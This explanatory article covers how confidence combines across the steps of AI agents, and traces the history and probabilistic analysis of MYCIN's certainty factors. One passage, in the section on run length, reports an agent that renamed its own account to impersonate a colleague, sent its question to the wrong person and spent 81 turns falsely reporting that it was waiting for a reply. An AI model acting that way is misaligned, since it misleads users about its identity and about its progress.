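# Combining uncertainty across the steps of an AI agent, and what the failure of certainty factors teaches

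## Agents, chains of steps and degrees of confidence

Combining uncertainty across steps means turning doubts about the parts of a chain of reasoning into a degree of belief in its conclusion. The builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, needed a way to do this and used certainty factors, which were numbers from −1 to 1 that experts attached to rules and the programs combined using simple formulas. Probability models later replaced them. The problem has returned with AI agents, which are language models that act in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. An agent can state its confidence as a number or in words, and a later step or another agent may then build on that statement.

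Suppose someone asks a research agent how much water a city uses per resident. The agent searches the web and chooses the utility's annual report, with a stated confidence of 90% that this is the right document. It then reads a total from a table (95% confidence), divides by the population (99% confidence) and reports 212 litres per person per day, "confidence 95%". How confident should the reader be in that figure?

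A reader could put the probability that the answer is correct at 95%, based on the final message, or at 90%, based on the weakest step. Multiplying the three step confidences gives 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85%. That product is the probability that every step succeeded only if each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and the reader can't tell whether the agent's numbers mean that. Even then, it isn't exactly the probability that the answer is correct, because the answer can be right even if a step failed. For example, last year's report might happen to contain the same total. If the agent then finds 212 in a newspaper, confidence in the answer should rise by an amount that depends on where the newspaper got the figure.

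Any system of this kind, old or new, does five things with a confidence. It states the confidence, as with the 90% on the document. It passes the result to the next step, with or without the number. It chains conclusions, using each as evidence for the next (serial combination). It pools several reports about the same claim, as with the utility and the newspaper (parallel combination). Finally, the system or its user acts, by publishing the figure or going back to check it. A number that is sensible at one of these points can become misleading at the next.

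### How agents work and how long they run

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The web-search agents in *LongSearchEval* (2026) work in a simple loop. The model writes out some reasoning from the history so far and picks a tool and its inputs. The harness then adds the search results, page text or error message to the history. After the last round, the model writes its answer from the whole history. A step is one action and its result, and a run, which papers often call a "trajectory", is the complete sequence of steps on a task. Some agents also carry information from one run to the next. Those in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) are idle most of the time, start when an event occurs, do the task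 and save information about what happened. A doubtful conclusion from one run can therefore carry over into later ones.

Run lengths vary widely with the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs average 28 steps on a software-engineering benchmark, 33 on a computer-terminal benchmark and 10 on a scientific-analysis benchmark, with a maximum of 200. The runs in *AgentHorizon* (2026), where agents operate desktop applications, are longer, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. These counts are not strictly comparable, because a step can mean a model response or a tool call, and one response can contain several calls. The runs in *Interlock* (2026), for example, average about 28 model responses but 42 tool calls. A confidence "per step" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a step.

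Clock time varies just as much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but that the longest 0.1% of stretches had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November the new models had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check. The stock-ordering agent that Prakash (2026) describes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* may take weeks to complete one order, nearly all of it spent waiting for managers and suppliers. The much-quoted "time horizons" of the evaluation organisation METR, explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a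 human expert, not how long an agent runs.

The number of steps in a run can also mislead readers about where the risk lies. Wang and colleagues examine a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two actions changed anything outside the agent, and its false belief that Alex had received the question decided the outcome. A reader would learn very little about such a run from the average confidence across its 98 steps.

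Uncertainty can also fall as an agent takes more steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a flight-booking agent that is initially unsure of the customer's dates and budget. It can ask the customer or query the database, and then book with better reason for confidence. They therefore separate the uncertainty of a single turn from that of the whole run. A method that can only lower confidence as steps accumulate cannot account for a question that reduced the uncertainty.

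### Probability, odds and evidence

Take the hypothesis that 212 litres is the correct figure, and suppose the reader gives it a probability of 50% before looking any further. This is the prior. The odds are the probability divided by its complement, p/(1 − p), here 1 to 1. Now a newspaper prints 212. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.9 if the figure is correct and 0.3 if it is wrong, since wrong numbers get into print too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

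posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. This is the posterior, the belief after the evidence.

A more sceptical reader who started at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9. The same newspaper moves those odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The evidence was equally strong for both readers, yet one now thinks the figure is probably right and the other thinks it is probably wrong. The likelihood ratio describes the update, which is how much the evidence changes a belief, and the posterior is the resulting belief. A number such as "0.75" on a claim could stand for either an update or a posterior, and certainty factors were meant as updates.

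A second newspaper also prints 212. If its staff obtained the number separately, the two reports may be conditionally independent, meaning that once one knows whether 212 is correct or wrong, reading the first paper does not change the chance that the second prints it. The reports are still not independent outright. For the reader who began at 50%, the chance that the second paper prints 212 rises from 60% to 75% after the first report, because that report makes the figure more credible. Conditional independence allows the two likelihood ratios to be multiplied, giving 3 × 3 = 9, and the posterior rises to 90%.

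If the second paper simply copied the first, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief should stay at 75%. Treating the copy as independent evidence cuts the apparent chance of error from 25% to 10%, even though there is no new evidence. The reader may not be able to tell from the two reports alone whether the second is a copy.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

A source of probabilities is calibrated if the claims it gives a probability of 80% turn out right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts claims into groups of similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which doesn't require groups, is the average squared difference between the stated probability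 and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better, and a source that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't make an agent's stated confidence useful. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. An agent that wrote "46%" under every such task would be perfectly calibrated on them, but the number wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check.

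Three invented scorers make the point in figures. Each judges the same 200 runs, of which 140 succeeded.

| Scorer | Stated confidence | Runs that succeeded | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 200 | 140 of 200 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 150, 10% on 50 | 135 of 150, 5 of 50 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 95% on 150, 30% on 50 | 135 of 150, 5 of 50 | 0.088 | 0.102 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is more useful to someone who has time to check only 50 runs. With B, the user can check the runs marked 10% and find 45 of the 60 failures. With A, the user must pick at random and will find about 15. C is badly calibrated but still far more useful than A, because it separates the runs exactly as B does. Given enough past results, a user can correct C by relabelling 95% as 90% and 30% as 10%, but no relabelling can make A separate the runs.

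The Brier score reflects this difference because it depends on separation as well as calibration. The AUROC measures separation alone, as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Scorer A has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, while B and C both have 0.86. Oh and colleagues similarly require that successful runs show lower uncertainty on average than failed ones. Scorer A does not meet this requirement, despite its ECE of zero.

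Calibration is also a property of a collection of claims, not of any single claim. Suppose half of A's runs were easy, with 95 successes in 100, and half were hard, with 45 in 100. Its 70% confidence is 25 points too low on the easy tasks and 25 points too high on the hard ones, and the errors cancel in the total. If A is given only the hard tasks, it will be badly overconfident despite its good ECE.

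### MYCIN and the Bayesian programs before it

An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that conclusion", and applied them to a case, asking the user for facts as it went. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, covered the diagnosis and treatment of meningitis and blood infections. It had about 200 rules on blood infections in 1975 and later grew to about 500 rules, with most of the additions concerning meningitis. It based its treatment recommendations on the leading hypotheses about the organism responsible, and did not have to settle on one.

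*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules avoided certainties, using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". DENDRAL, an earlier system that worked with mass spectrometry data, did not have this problem because its rules were categorical and nested so that contradictory evidence never arose. No such nesting emerged for infections. MYCIN's builders therefore let rules draw conclusions with varying degrees of certainty, and stored a number with every fact to represent the degree of belief in it. One patient's record could then list several competing organisms, each with its own weight. The builders first intended to use probabilities from 0 to 1 and combine them by Bayes' rule, as most diagnosis programs of the time did.

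Those programs were simple because they made two assumptions, which Heckerman sets out in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. He calls the scheme "idiot-Bayes", though it is now usually called naive Bayes. The first assumption is that the possible diseases are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so the patient has exactly one disease on the list. The second is that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease, so once the disease is known, one finding doesn't change the probability of another. For ten yes-or-no findings, a full description of how they occur together in one disease takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities. With conditional independence it takes only ten, which an expert can supply.

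The assumptions were often false. A patient can have two infections at once, but a program that treats diseases as mutually exclusive must make their probabilities add up to 100%, so evidence for one infection lowers the probability of the others. Two symptoms caused by the same inflammation are not independent evidence, so a program that multiplies their likelihoods counts the inflammation twice. Heckerman writes that the certainty-factor model was an attempt to avoid these assumptions, but he concludes that it did no better, and that in some circumstances its formulas implicitly assumed even more independence than idiot-Bayes had.

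MYCIN's builders also had practical reasons for keeping certainty factors. In January 1976 Edward Shortliffe, who had developed them with Bruce Buchanan, outlined five alternative models in an internal memo and recommended careful consideration of one that added prior probabilities for the hypotheses. The group never implemented it. Time was short, MYCIN was already making very good decisions, and some of the builders preferred one number per rule to a sounder method that required experts to supply two or more. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had pressed them early on to state whether they were modelling how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither. They wanted a program whose decisions were as good as an expert's and made sense to practising doctors.

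## How MYCIN calculated with certainty factors

MYCIN stored a certainty factor (CF) with each fact about a patient, as it did with each rule. Shortliffe describes how the CFs on facts were set in *Details of the Consultation System*. If a doctor answered one of the program's questions without adding a number, the answer got a CF of 1. A less certain doctor could add a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. The builders used whole numbers partly to discourage doctors from comparing them with probabilities. For example, a doctor asked how an organism grew might enter clumps at 6, chains at 3 and pairs at −8. The program would store all three values, with CFs of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8. It stored its own conclusions in the same form. It recorded the source of each value separately, but the formulas used only the CF.

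Under one of the experts' rules, an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic belongs to the enterobacteria with a CF of 0.8. When the program displayed a rule in English, it described a CF of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", one from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive", and anything lower as "weakly suggestive".

### The original definition

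Shortliffe and Buchanan published a formal definition in 1975. It starts from two quantities, the measure of belief (MB) and the measure of disbelief (MD). Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis and P(h|e) for its posterior. Leaving aside hypotheses that are already certain or impossible, the definition is:

MB = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)] if the evidence raises the probability, otherwise 0

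MD = [P(h) − P(h|e)] / P(h) if the evidence lowers it, otherwise 0

CF = MB − MD

MB is the share of the doubt that the evidence removes. If a newspaper report raises the probability that a figure is correct from 50% to 75%, it removes half of the doubt, so MB is 0.5 and the CF is 0.5. MD is the share of the belief that the evidence removes. A fall from 50% to 20% removes three-fifths of the belief, so MD is 0.6 and the CF is −0.6. A single piece of evidence can raise or lower the probability but not both, so one of the two measures is zero until the program combines several pieces.

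Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper that dates from 1986, explains that Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive exact formulas for combining CFs from this definition. They instead proposed the approximate formulas that MYCIN used, and defended them by showing that they had certain desirable properties. For instance, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the result.

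### From premise to conclusion

Before MYCIN could apply a rule, it had to score the rule's premise, the "if" part. For conditions joined by "and", it took the lowest of their CFs. For conditions joined by "or", it took the highest. It then multiplied the premise's score by the CF on the rule, which is serial combination:

CF of the conclusion = CF of the rule × CF of the premise

In Shortliffe's example, the program assigns a CF of 1.0 to an organism being gram-negative, 0.8 to its being rod-shaped and 0.6 to its being aerobic. The premise takes the lowest of these values, 0.6. The enterobacteria rule has a CF of 0.8, so its conclusion gets a CF of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In Heckerman's example, a rule with a CF of 0.9 infers a heart attack from chest pain and shortness of breath together. The patient grimaces, which supports chest pain at 0.7, and clutches his throat, which supports shortness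 of breath at 0.9. The lower value is 0.7, so the CF for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Taking the minimum discards a lot of information. The premise about the organism would still score 0.6 if all three of its conditions were at 0.6, although three doubtful observations seem a weaker basis than one doubtful and two fairly solid ones. In serial combination, a rule also contributes nothing if its premise has a negative CF, so evidence that the organism is *not* rod-shaped would not count against the enterobacteria unless an expert had written another rule for that case.

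### The 0.2 cut-off

A condition counted as true only if its CF was above 0.2. At 0.2 or below, MYCIN treated it as unknown and abandoned the rule. Shortliffe reports that the builders selected this value empirically, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the reasons for having a cut-off. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. It looked for rules that could establish the conclusion, then for rules that could establish their premises, and it asked the doctor when it ran out of rules. Without a cut-off, very weak support for a rule's first condition would have made MYCIN seek evidence for the remaining conditions, perhaps with more questions for the doctor. That work would have been nearly wasted, because a premise takes the lowest CF among its conditions, so the rule could never have contributed more than 0.2.

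Jerry Wallis, who later used CFs in a program that reasoned about causes, applied the same logic to chains of rules. If three rules in a row have CFs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the final conclusion has a CF of at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or just under 0.2, even when the first premise is certain. The program therefore doesn't need to ask a question that only serves to establish that premise.

The 0.2 threshold that made this saving possible also introduced a jump in the arithmetic. If a rule has a CF of 1, a premise at 0.21 yields a conclusion at 0.21, but a premise at 0.20 yields nothing. The jump mattered to Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules in early 1976. He gave many of them CFs of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 and expected several to add up. Under the formula for pooling evidence, two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is too low to affect later rules, but a third raises the total to 0.27,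 which is high enough. Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected that small changes to such numbers would decide which other rules could fire. He doubted that an expert could weigh each fragment of evidence apart from its context, and he suspected that Yu's small rules were pieces of larger ones. Yu replied that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent.

### Several rules for one conclusion

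Often more than one rule supports the same hypothesis. Parallel combination merges their contributions. If two rules contribute X and Y, both positive, the result is:

X + Y − XY

This equals 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), so each positive contribution narrows the gap between the CF and 1. A contribution of 0.8 leaves a gap of 0.2, and a second contribution of 0.5 halves that gap, giving 0.9. The order makes no difference. Two negative contributions combine in the same way with the signs reversed, so −0.8 and −0.5 give −0.9.

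Heckerman's burglar alarm uses both kinds of combination. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, who says that he can hear an alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is known for practical jokes, so his call supports "the alarm is sounding" with a CF of only 0.5. Another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, sometimes drinks but is far more reliable, and a call from her has a CF of 0.9. A third rule leads from the alarm to a burglary, with a CF of 0.99. If both neighbours call, the calculation has two steps:

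alarm: 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

burglary: 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94

The 0.94 is a belief update, not a 94% probability of a burglary, since the calculation includes no prior.

Doubt about a fact enters the calculation at the start of the chain. Suppose Holmes is not quite sure that the second caller was Mrs. Gibbons and gives that fact a certainty factor of 0.8. Her call then contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of 0.9. The resulting certainty factors are 0.86 for the alarm and 0.85 for the burglary.

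To keep a conclusion from supporting itself through a loop of rules, MYCIN ignored any rule whose premise needed the quantity it was working out. Shortliffe describes a few deliberate exceptions, such as a rule that certain skin lesions strengthen an existing suspicion of the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN held these rules back until it had tried all the others. If two of them applied to the same conclusion, their order could still change the final CF, even though the formula itself doesn't depend on order.

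### The revision of about 1977

Until about 1977, MYCIN handled conflicting evidence by keeping two running totals for each hypothesis. It merged all the supporting contributions into one MB and all the contrary ones into one MD, then subtracted. The trouble was that MB could never exceed 1. Eight or nine supporting rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring it to 0.999, after which further support could add almost nothing. One contrary rule at 0.8 still took off its full amount:

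0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

A single contrary rule could lower the certainty factor of a heavily supported hypothesis to just below the cut-off, and MYCIN would then treat the hypothesis as unknown. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led the program to incorrect inferences.

Bill van Melle, another member of the group, changed the formula for contributions of opposite sign to:

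(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

The same evidence now gives 0.199/0.2 = 0.995, so the hypothesis's CF stays near 0.99. A contrary rule now exactly cancels a supporting rule of the same strength. Support of 0.8 multiplies the gap between the CF and 1 by 0.2, and opposition of 0.8 multiplies it by 5, which here widens the gap from 0.001 to 0.005. The formula is undefined only when one rule proves the hypothesis and another disproves it, because it then divides zero by zero.

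The revision could matter with as few as two rules. In Heckerman's example of mixed evidence, a person likes parties, which supports being an extrovert with a CF of 0.8, and solo backpacking trips, which count against it with a CF of −0.5. The old method combines these into 0.3 and the new one into 0.6. If being an extrovert supports doing social work with a CF of 0.4, the CF for social work is 0.12 by the old method, below the cut-off, and 0.24 by the new one, above it. The change is small when the two CFs are 0.55 and −0.5, where the combined value rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

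Van Melle's second reason was storage. Under the old method the program had to store both totals, because if it kept only their difference, the result would depend on the order of the rules. If it had kept only the 0.199, another supporting rule at 0.5 would have raised that to 0.60. If the same rule had come before the contrary one, the result would have been about 0.20. The new formula needs only a single running CF and gives the same result in either order.

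A contrary rule could therefore no longer cancel a lot of supporting evidence. The original 0.999 may still have been too high, because repeated parallel combination quickly pushes a CF towards 1 even when each rule is weak.

### One rule or three

The rule "if A or B or C, then D" is logically equivalent to three separate rules that conclude D from A, from B and from C. MYCIN's rule language did not allow a premise whose main connective was "or", and the builders encouraged rule writers to split such rules. Carli Scott, a member of the group, pointed out that a writer could avoid splitting the rule by putting the "or" inside an "and" with only one clause. The single rule and the three separate rules then gave different answers.

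Give each rule a CF of 0.6:

| What the program holds | One rule with "or" | Three separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| A certain, B and C unknown | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B and C all certain | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| A at 0.9, B at 0.5, C at 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The single rule uses only the strongest condition. The separate rules each contribute, and parallel combination adds up their contributions as if each were independent evidence. The single rule is probably closer to what the expert meant if A, B and C are signs of the same underlying problem, while the separate rules may be closer if they are unrelated findings. The expert may never have considered this difference when choosing how to write the rule.

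*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that a rule writer could adjust the CFs to make the versions agree, but that rule writers would probably not do so and that the difference probably matters little in practice. The adjustment works for only one pattern of facts. Lowering the CF of each separate rule to 0.26 gives 0.6 when all three conditions are certain, but then A alone gives 0.26 instead of 0.6.

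### EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR

MYCIN's builders had kept its medical knowledge separate from the procedures that applied it, and hoped to reuse those procedures in other fields. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts that van Melle began testing this in 1974 with fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, taken from a Pontiac service manual. The experiment worked, but it didn't test CFs in a new field because every rule was certain. The general version became EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". Anyone using it to build a new system supplied the rules and inherited the inference method, including the CF formulas. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reports that EMYCIN had been used to build consultation systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

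PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration program developed at the research institute SRI, took a different route. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, accepted that experts would have to supply judgements where statistics were lacking, but asked for those judgements as probabilities. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, a study from the 1980s, set out the formulas. Each conclusion C and each piece of evidence E has a prior probability. Each rule needs the probability of C if E is true and if E is false. When the user gives E a new probability, P′(E), the program finds the new probability of C by drawing straight lines between the known points:

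if P′(E) is above P(E): P(C) + [P(C|E) − P(C)] × [P′(E) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)]

if P′(E) is below P(E): P(C|not E) + [P(C) − P(C|not E)] × P′(E) / P(E)

Say an ore deposit has a prior probability of 10% and a certain type of rock has a prior of 20%. The probability of a deposit is 40% if the rock is present and 2.5% if it is absent. If a geologist is 60% sure the rock is present, the probability of a deposit rises to 25%. If the geologist is only 20% sure, it stays at 10%, because the program already assumed a 20% chance of the rock.

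To pool several pieces of evidence, PROSPECTOR converts each result to odds and divides by the prior odds to get an effective likelihood ratio. It then multiplies the prior odds by these ratios. In the example, the first finding raises the odds of a deposit from 1:9 to 3:9, a ratio of 3. A second finding with the same ratio raises them to 9:9, or a probability of 50%. Evidence against the deposit has a ratio below 1, so the same multiplication handles conflicting findings without a special formula. But PROSPECTOR used the minimum for conditions joined by "and" and the maximum for those joined by "or", as MYCIN did.

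## What a certainty factor means and what its rules assume

MYCIN's builders intended a certainty factor (CF) to measure how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, but they and their experts often treated it as the belief itself. Under the original definition, the CF of supporting evidence is the fraction of the doubt (one minus the prior probability) that the evidence removes. The mistake was easy to make because this fraction is almost the same as the posterior probability when the prior is close to zero. If a test raises the probability of a rare organism from 1% to 40%, the CF is 0.39/0.99, or about 0.39, and a doctor who reads it as a 39% probability is nearly right. But evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 60% has a CF of only 0.2, and a doctor who reads that as a probability will think the hypothesis unlikely.

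According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders defended ignoring priors largely by arguing that priors are small. If many hypotheses compete and nothing yet favours one of them, each has a low probability. That was reasonable for the identity of an organism, MYCIN's main diagnostic question. But the program used the same arithmetic for all its uncertain facts, including yes-or-no ones. One of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%, so its CF can be far from its posterior.

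The approximation also conflicts with the way MYCIN used its rules, as Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) point out in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the 1980s. Each rule had one CF, which applied regardless of earlier evidence. If that CF were the posterior, earlier evidence could have no effect on the belief held after the rule was applied.

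Horvitz and Heckerman add that this confusion led MYCIN's builders to collect absolute beliefs from experts where the formulas needed updates. Their source is a personal communication from Lawrence Fagan, a member of the MYCIN group. Heckerman gives examples of the group's wording in early versions: "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?" Only the second question is about a change in belief. If a hypothesis has a prior of 50% and the finding is irrelevant to it, an expert can correctly answer 0.5 to the first question, although the update is zero. Two such rules would combine to a CF of 0.75, even though neither finding is evidence for the hypothesis.

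INTERNIST-1, an expert system for internal medicine, had the same problem as MYCIN. Its "evoking strengths" were experts' ratings, from 0 to 5, of how strongly they should consider a diagnosis given a finding. Its builders described these numbers as somewhat like posteriors, but the program added them up as if they were updates.

### Adams's analysis

Shortliffe and Buchanan had offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a large part of the model was probability theory with independence assumptions. His argument is simplest for the measure of disbelief (MD). By the definition and Bayes' theorem, 1 − MD equals P(e|h)/P(e), which compares how common a finding is among patients with the disease and among all patients. If two findings are independent both in the whole population and among patients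 with the disease, these ratios multiply:

1 − MD for both = (1 − MD₁) × (1 − MD₂)

This is MYCIN's formula for pooling contrary evidence. The formula for supporting evidence can be derived the same way, using patients without the disease instead of patients with it.

The problematic assumption is that symptoms are independent in the whole population. Two symptoms that both point to a disease will tend to occur together, because people who have the disease often have both. Adams showed how severely the assumption limits the numbers an expert can assign. Take a disease with a prior of 1/11 and a symptom with a measure of belief (MB) of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11. Independence means that a second symptom multiplies the probability by the same factor whether or not the first is present. That factor can be at most 11/8, because anything larger would raise 8/11 above 1, so the second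 symptom's MB can be at most 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). No population could fit an MB of 0.7 for both symptoms under this assumption, but MYCIN would not have warned an expert who entered those values.

Adams also objected to ranking hypotheses by CF. Suppose one hypothesis rises from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. Their CFs are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. A measure of updating should give the second hypothesis the larger value, because it gained more from the evidence, but it is a mistake to use that measure to decide which hypothesis is most probable. MYCIN's builders accepted the point, though it mattered less for a program that did not need a single best hypothesis.

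Under the original definition, multiplying CFs along a chain of rules is justified if the evidence bears on the final hypothesis only through the intermediate conclusion. This is a natural assumption, although Adams wrote that no natural set of assumptions would justify the multiplication. Suppose evidence raises the probability of the intermediate conclusion from 20% to 40%, a quarter of the way to certainty, so its CF is 0.25. If the intermediate conclusion were certain, it would raise the final hypothesis from 10% to 50%, a CF of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. Under the assumption, the evidence moves the final hypothesis a quarter of the way from 10% to 50%, which brings it to 20%. Its CF is then 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which equals 0.25 × 0.44.

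### Heckerman's repair

The original definition fails when evidence conflicts, because the result depends on the order in which the doctor enters the findings. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.4, and two findings have CFs of +0.7 and −0.5. If the supporting finding comes first, it removes 70% of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82. The contrary finding then removes half of the belief, which leaves 0.41. If the contrary finding comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, and the supporting finding then raises it to 0.76.

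Under the definition of a certainty factor (CF), the order of the findings can change the result. The definition measures supporting evidence as a fraction of the distance from the current probability to 1, while it measures contrary evidence as a fraction of the distance to 0, and each finding changes both distances for the next one. MYCIN's combining formula gave the same CF in either order, so it could not have been computing the CF as defined.

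Heckerman therefore kept the formula and looked for a definition that fitted it. Writing L for the likelihood ratio of the evidence, he set:

CF = (L − 1)/L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is below 1

Evidence with L = 1 does not change the probability of the hypothesis and has a CF of 0. The CF approaches 1 as L grows without limit. Evidence that is impossible if the hypothesis is true has a CF of −1.

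Parallel combination now follows from Bayes' theorem. For supporting evidence, the definition is the same as 1 − CF = 1/L. If two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, given the hypothesis and given its negation, their likelihood ratios multiply. With CFs of X and Y, this means:

1 − CF for both = 1/(L₁ × L₂) = (1 − X)(1 − Y)

CF for both = X + Y − XY

Van Melle's revised formula for conflicting evidence follows too. If the support has a CF of X and the opposition has a CF of −Z, their likelihood ratios are 1/(1 − X) and 1 − Z, and the product is (1 − Z)/(1 − X). When the support is stronger, this converts back to a CF of (X − Z)/(1 − Z), which is his formula. He had adopted it for practical reasons, and it turned out to be Bayes' theorem. In the example, +0.7 becomes a likelihood ratio of 10/3 and −0.5 becomes 1/2. In either order, they multiply the odds by 5/3 and raise the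 probability from 40% to about 53%.

Under this reading, the belief that goes with a CF depends heavily on the prior:

| CF | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 50% | Posterior from 10% | Posterior from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 56% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |

The last row describes Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm after both neighbours have called. If the alarm sounds on one day in a hundred, a CF of 0.95 gives only a 17% chance that it is sounding now.

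In 1878, the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence. He called it the "weight of evidence" because the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence add up, like weights on a scale. In Heckerman's version, the weight of a supporting finding is −ln(1 − CF). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same transformation to compare MYCIN's formula with other ways of pooling evidence.

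Heckerman proved that his definition is one of infinitely many that meet MYCIN's requirements for pooling, and that all of them are increasing functions of the likelihood ratio, L. The one he analysed most closely, (L − 1)/(L + 1), has a pooling formula that differs from MYCIN's by only a few percent in the case he plotted. Some of the others have pooling formulas that do little more than pick the strongest piece of evidence. The choice of definition also affects what an expert's number means. A CF of 0.6 stands for a likelihood ratio of 2.5 under the first definition and 4 under (L − 1)/(L + 1). An expert who is asked a vague question can't know which scale to answer on.

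The formula X + Y − XY also has a correct use in which X and Y are not updates. If two causes can independently produce an effect, with probabilities X and Y, the formula gives the probability that at least one of them does. Probability modellers call this a noisy-OR. *certainty factor like structures in bayesian belief networks* argues that the noisy-OR and its counterpart for "and" look like reinventions of the CF formulas, and that modellers have therefore underrated the older work. The algebra supports this comparison, but MYCIN's rules mostly ran the other way, from symptoms to causes.

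### The price in independence

Heckerman's derivation works only if the evidence is conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. MYCIN's experts never had to assert this. They asserted that each rule was modular, meaning that it deserved the same CF whatever else the doctor knew. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) describes how people judge the two conditions. To judge conditional independence, one imagines that the hypothesis is settled and asks how two pieces of evidence are related, whereas to judge modularity, one imagines that one piece of evidence is certain and asks whether it changes the force of another. Heckerman proved that the two conditions are equivalent for a likelihood-ratio measure, so anyone who wrote a MYCIN rule made a claim about every other rule with the same conclusion.

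Bill Clancey found in a memo of March 1976 that the formula for combining certainty factors can fail when one piece of evidence changes the strength of another. His example used three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, a cloudy sky supports it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at −0.9. For a 20% forecast in summer, the formula gave −0.8, but Clancey thought the right value was 0.21. When all three rules applied, it gave −0.71 and he wanted 0.5. Van Melle's later formula would have given −0.88, even further from his judgement. In a place with dry summers, clouds and a 20% forecast are much stronger evidence of rain in July than in January, and no formula that uses only the three numbers can account for that. Evidence from a common source causes the opposite error, because the formula counts the same information more than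 once.

Serial combination requires the two ends of the chain to be conditionally independent given the middle, and also given the negation of the middle. In the example of Mr. Holmes, the neighbours' calls must be evidence about the burglary only through the alarm.

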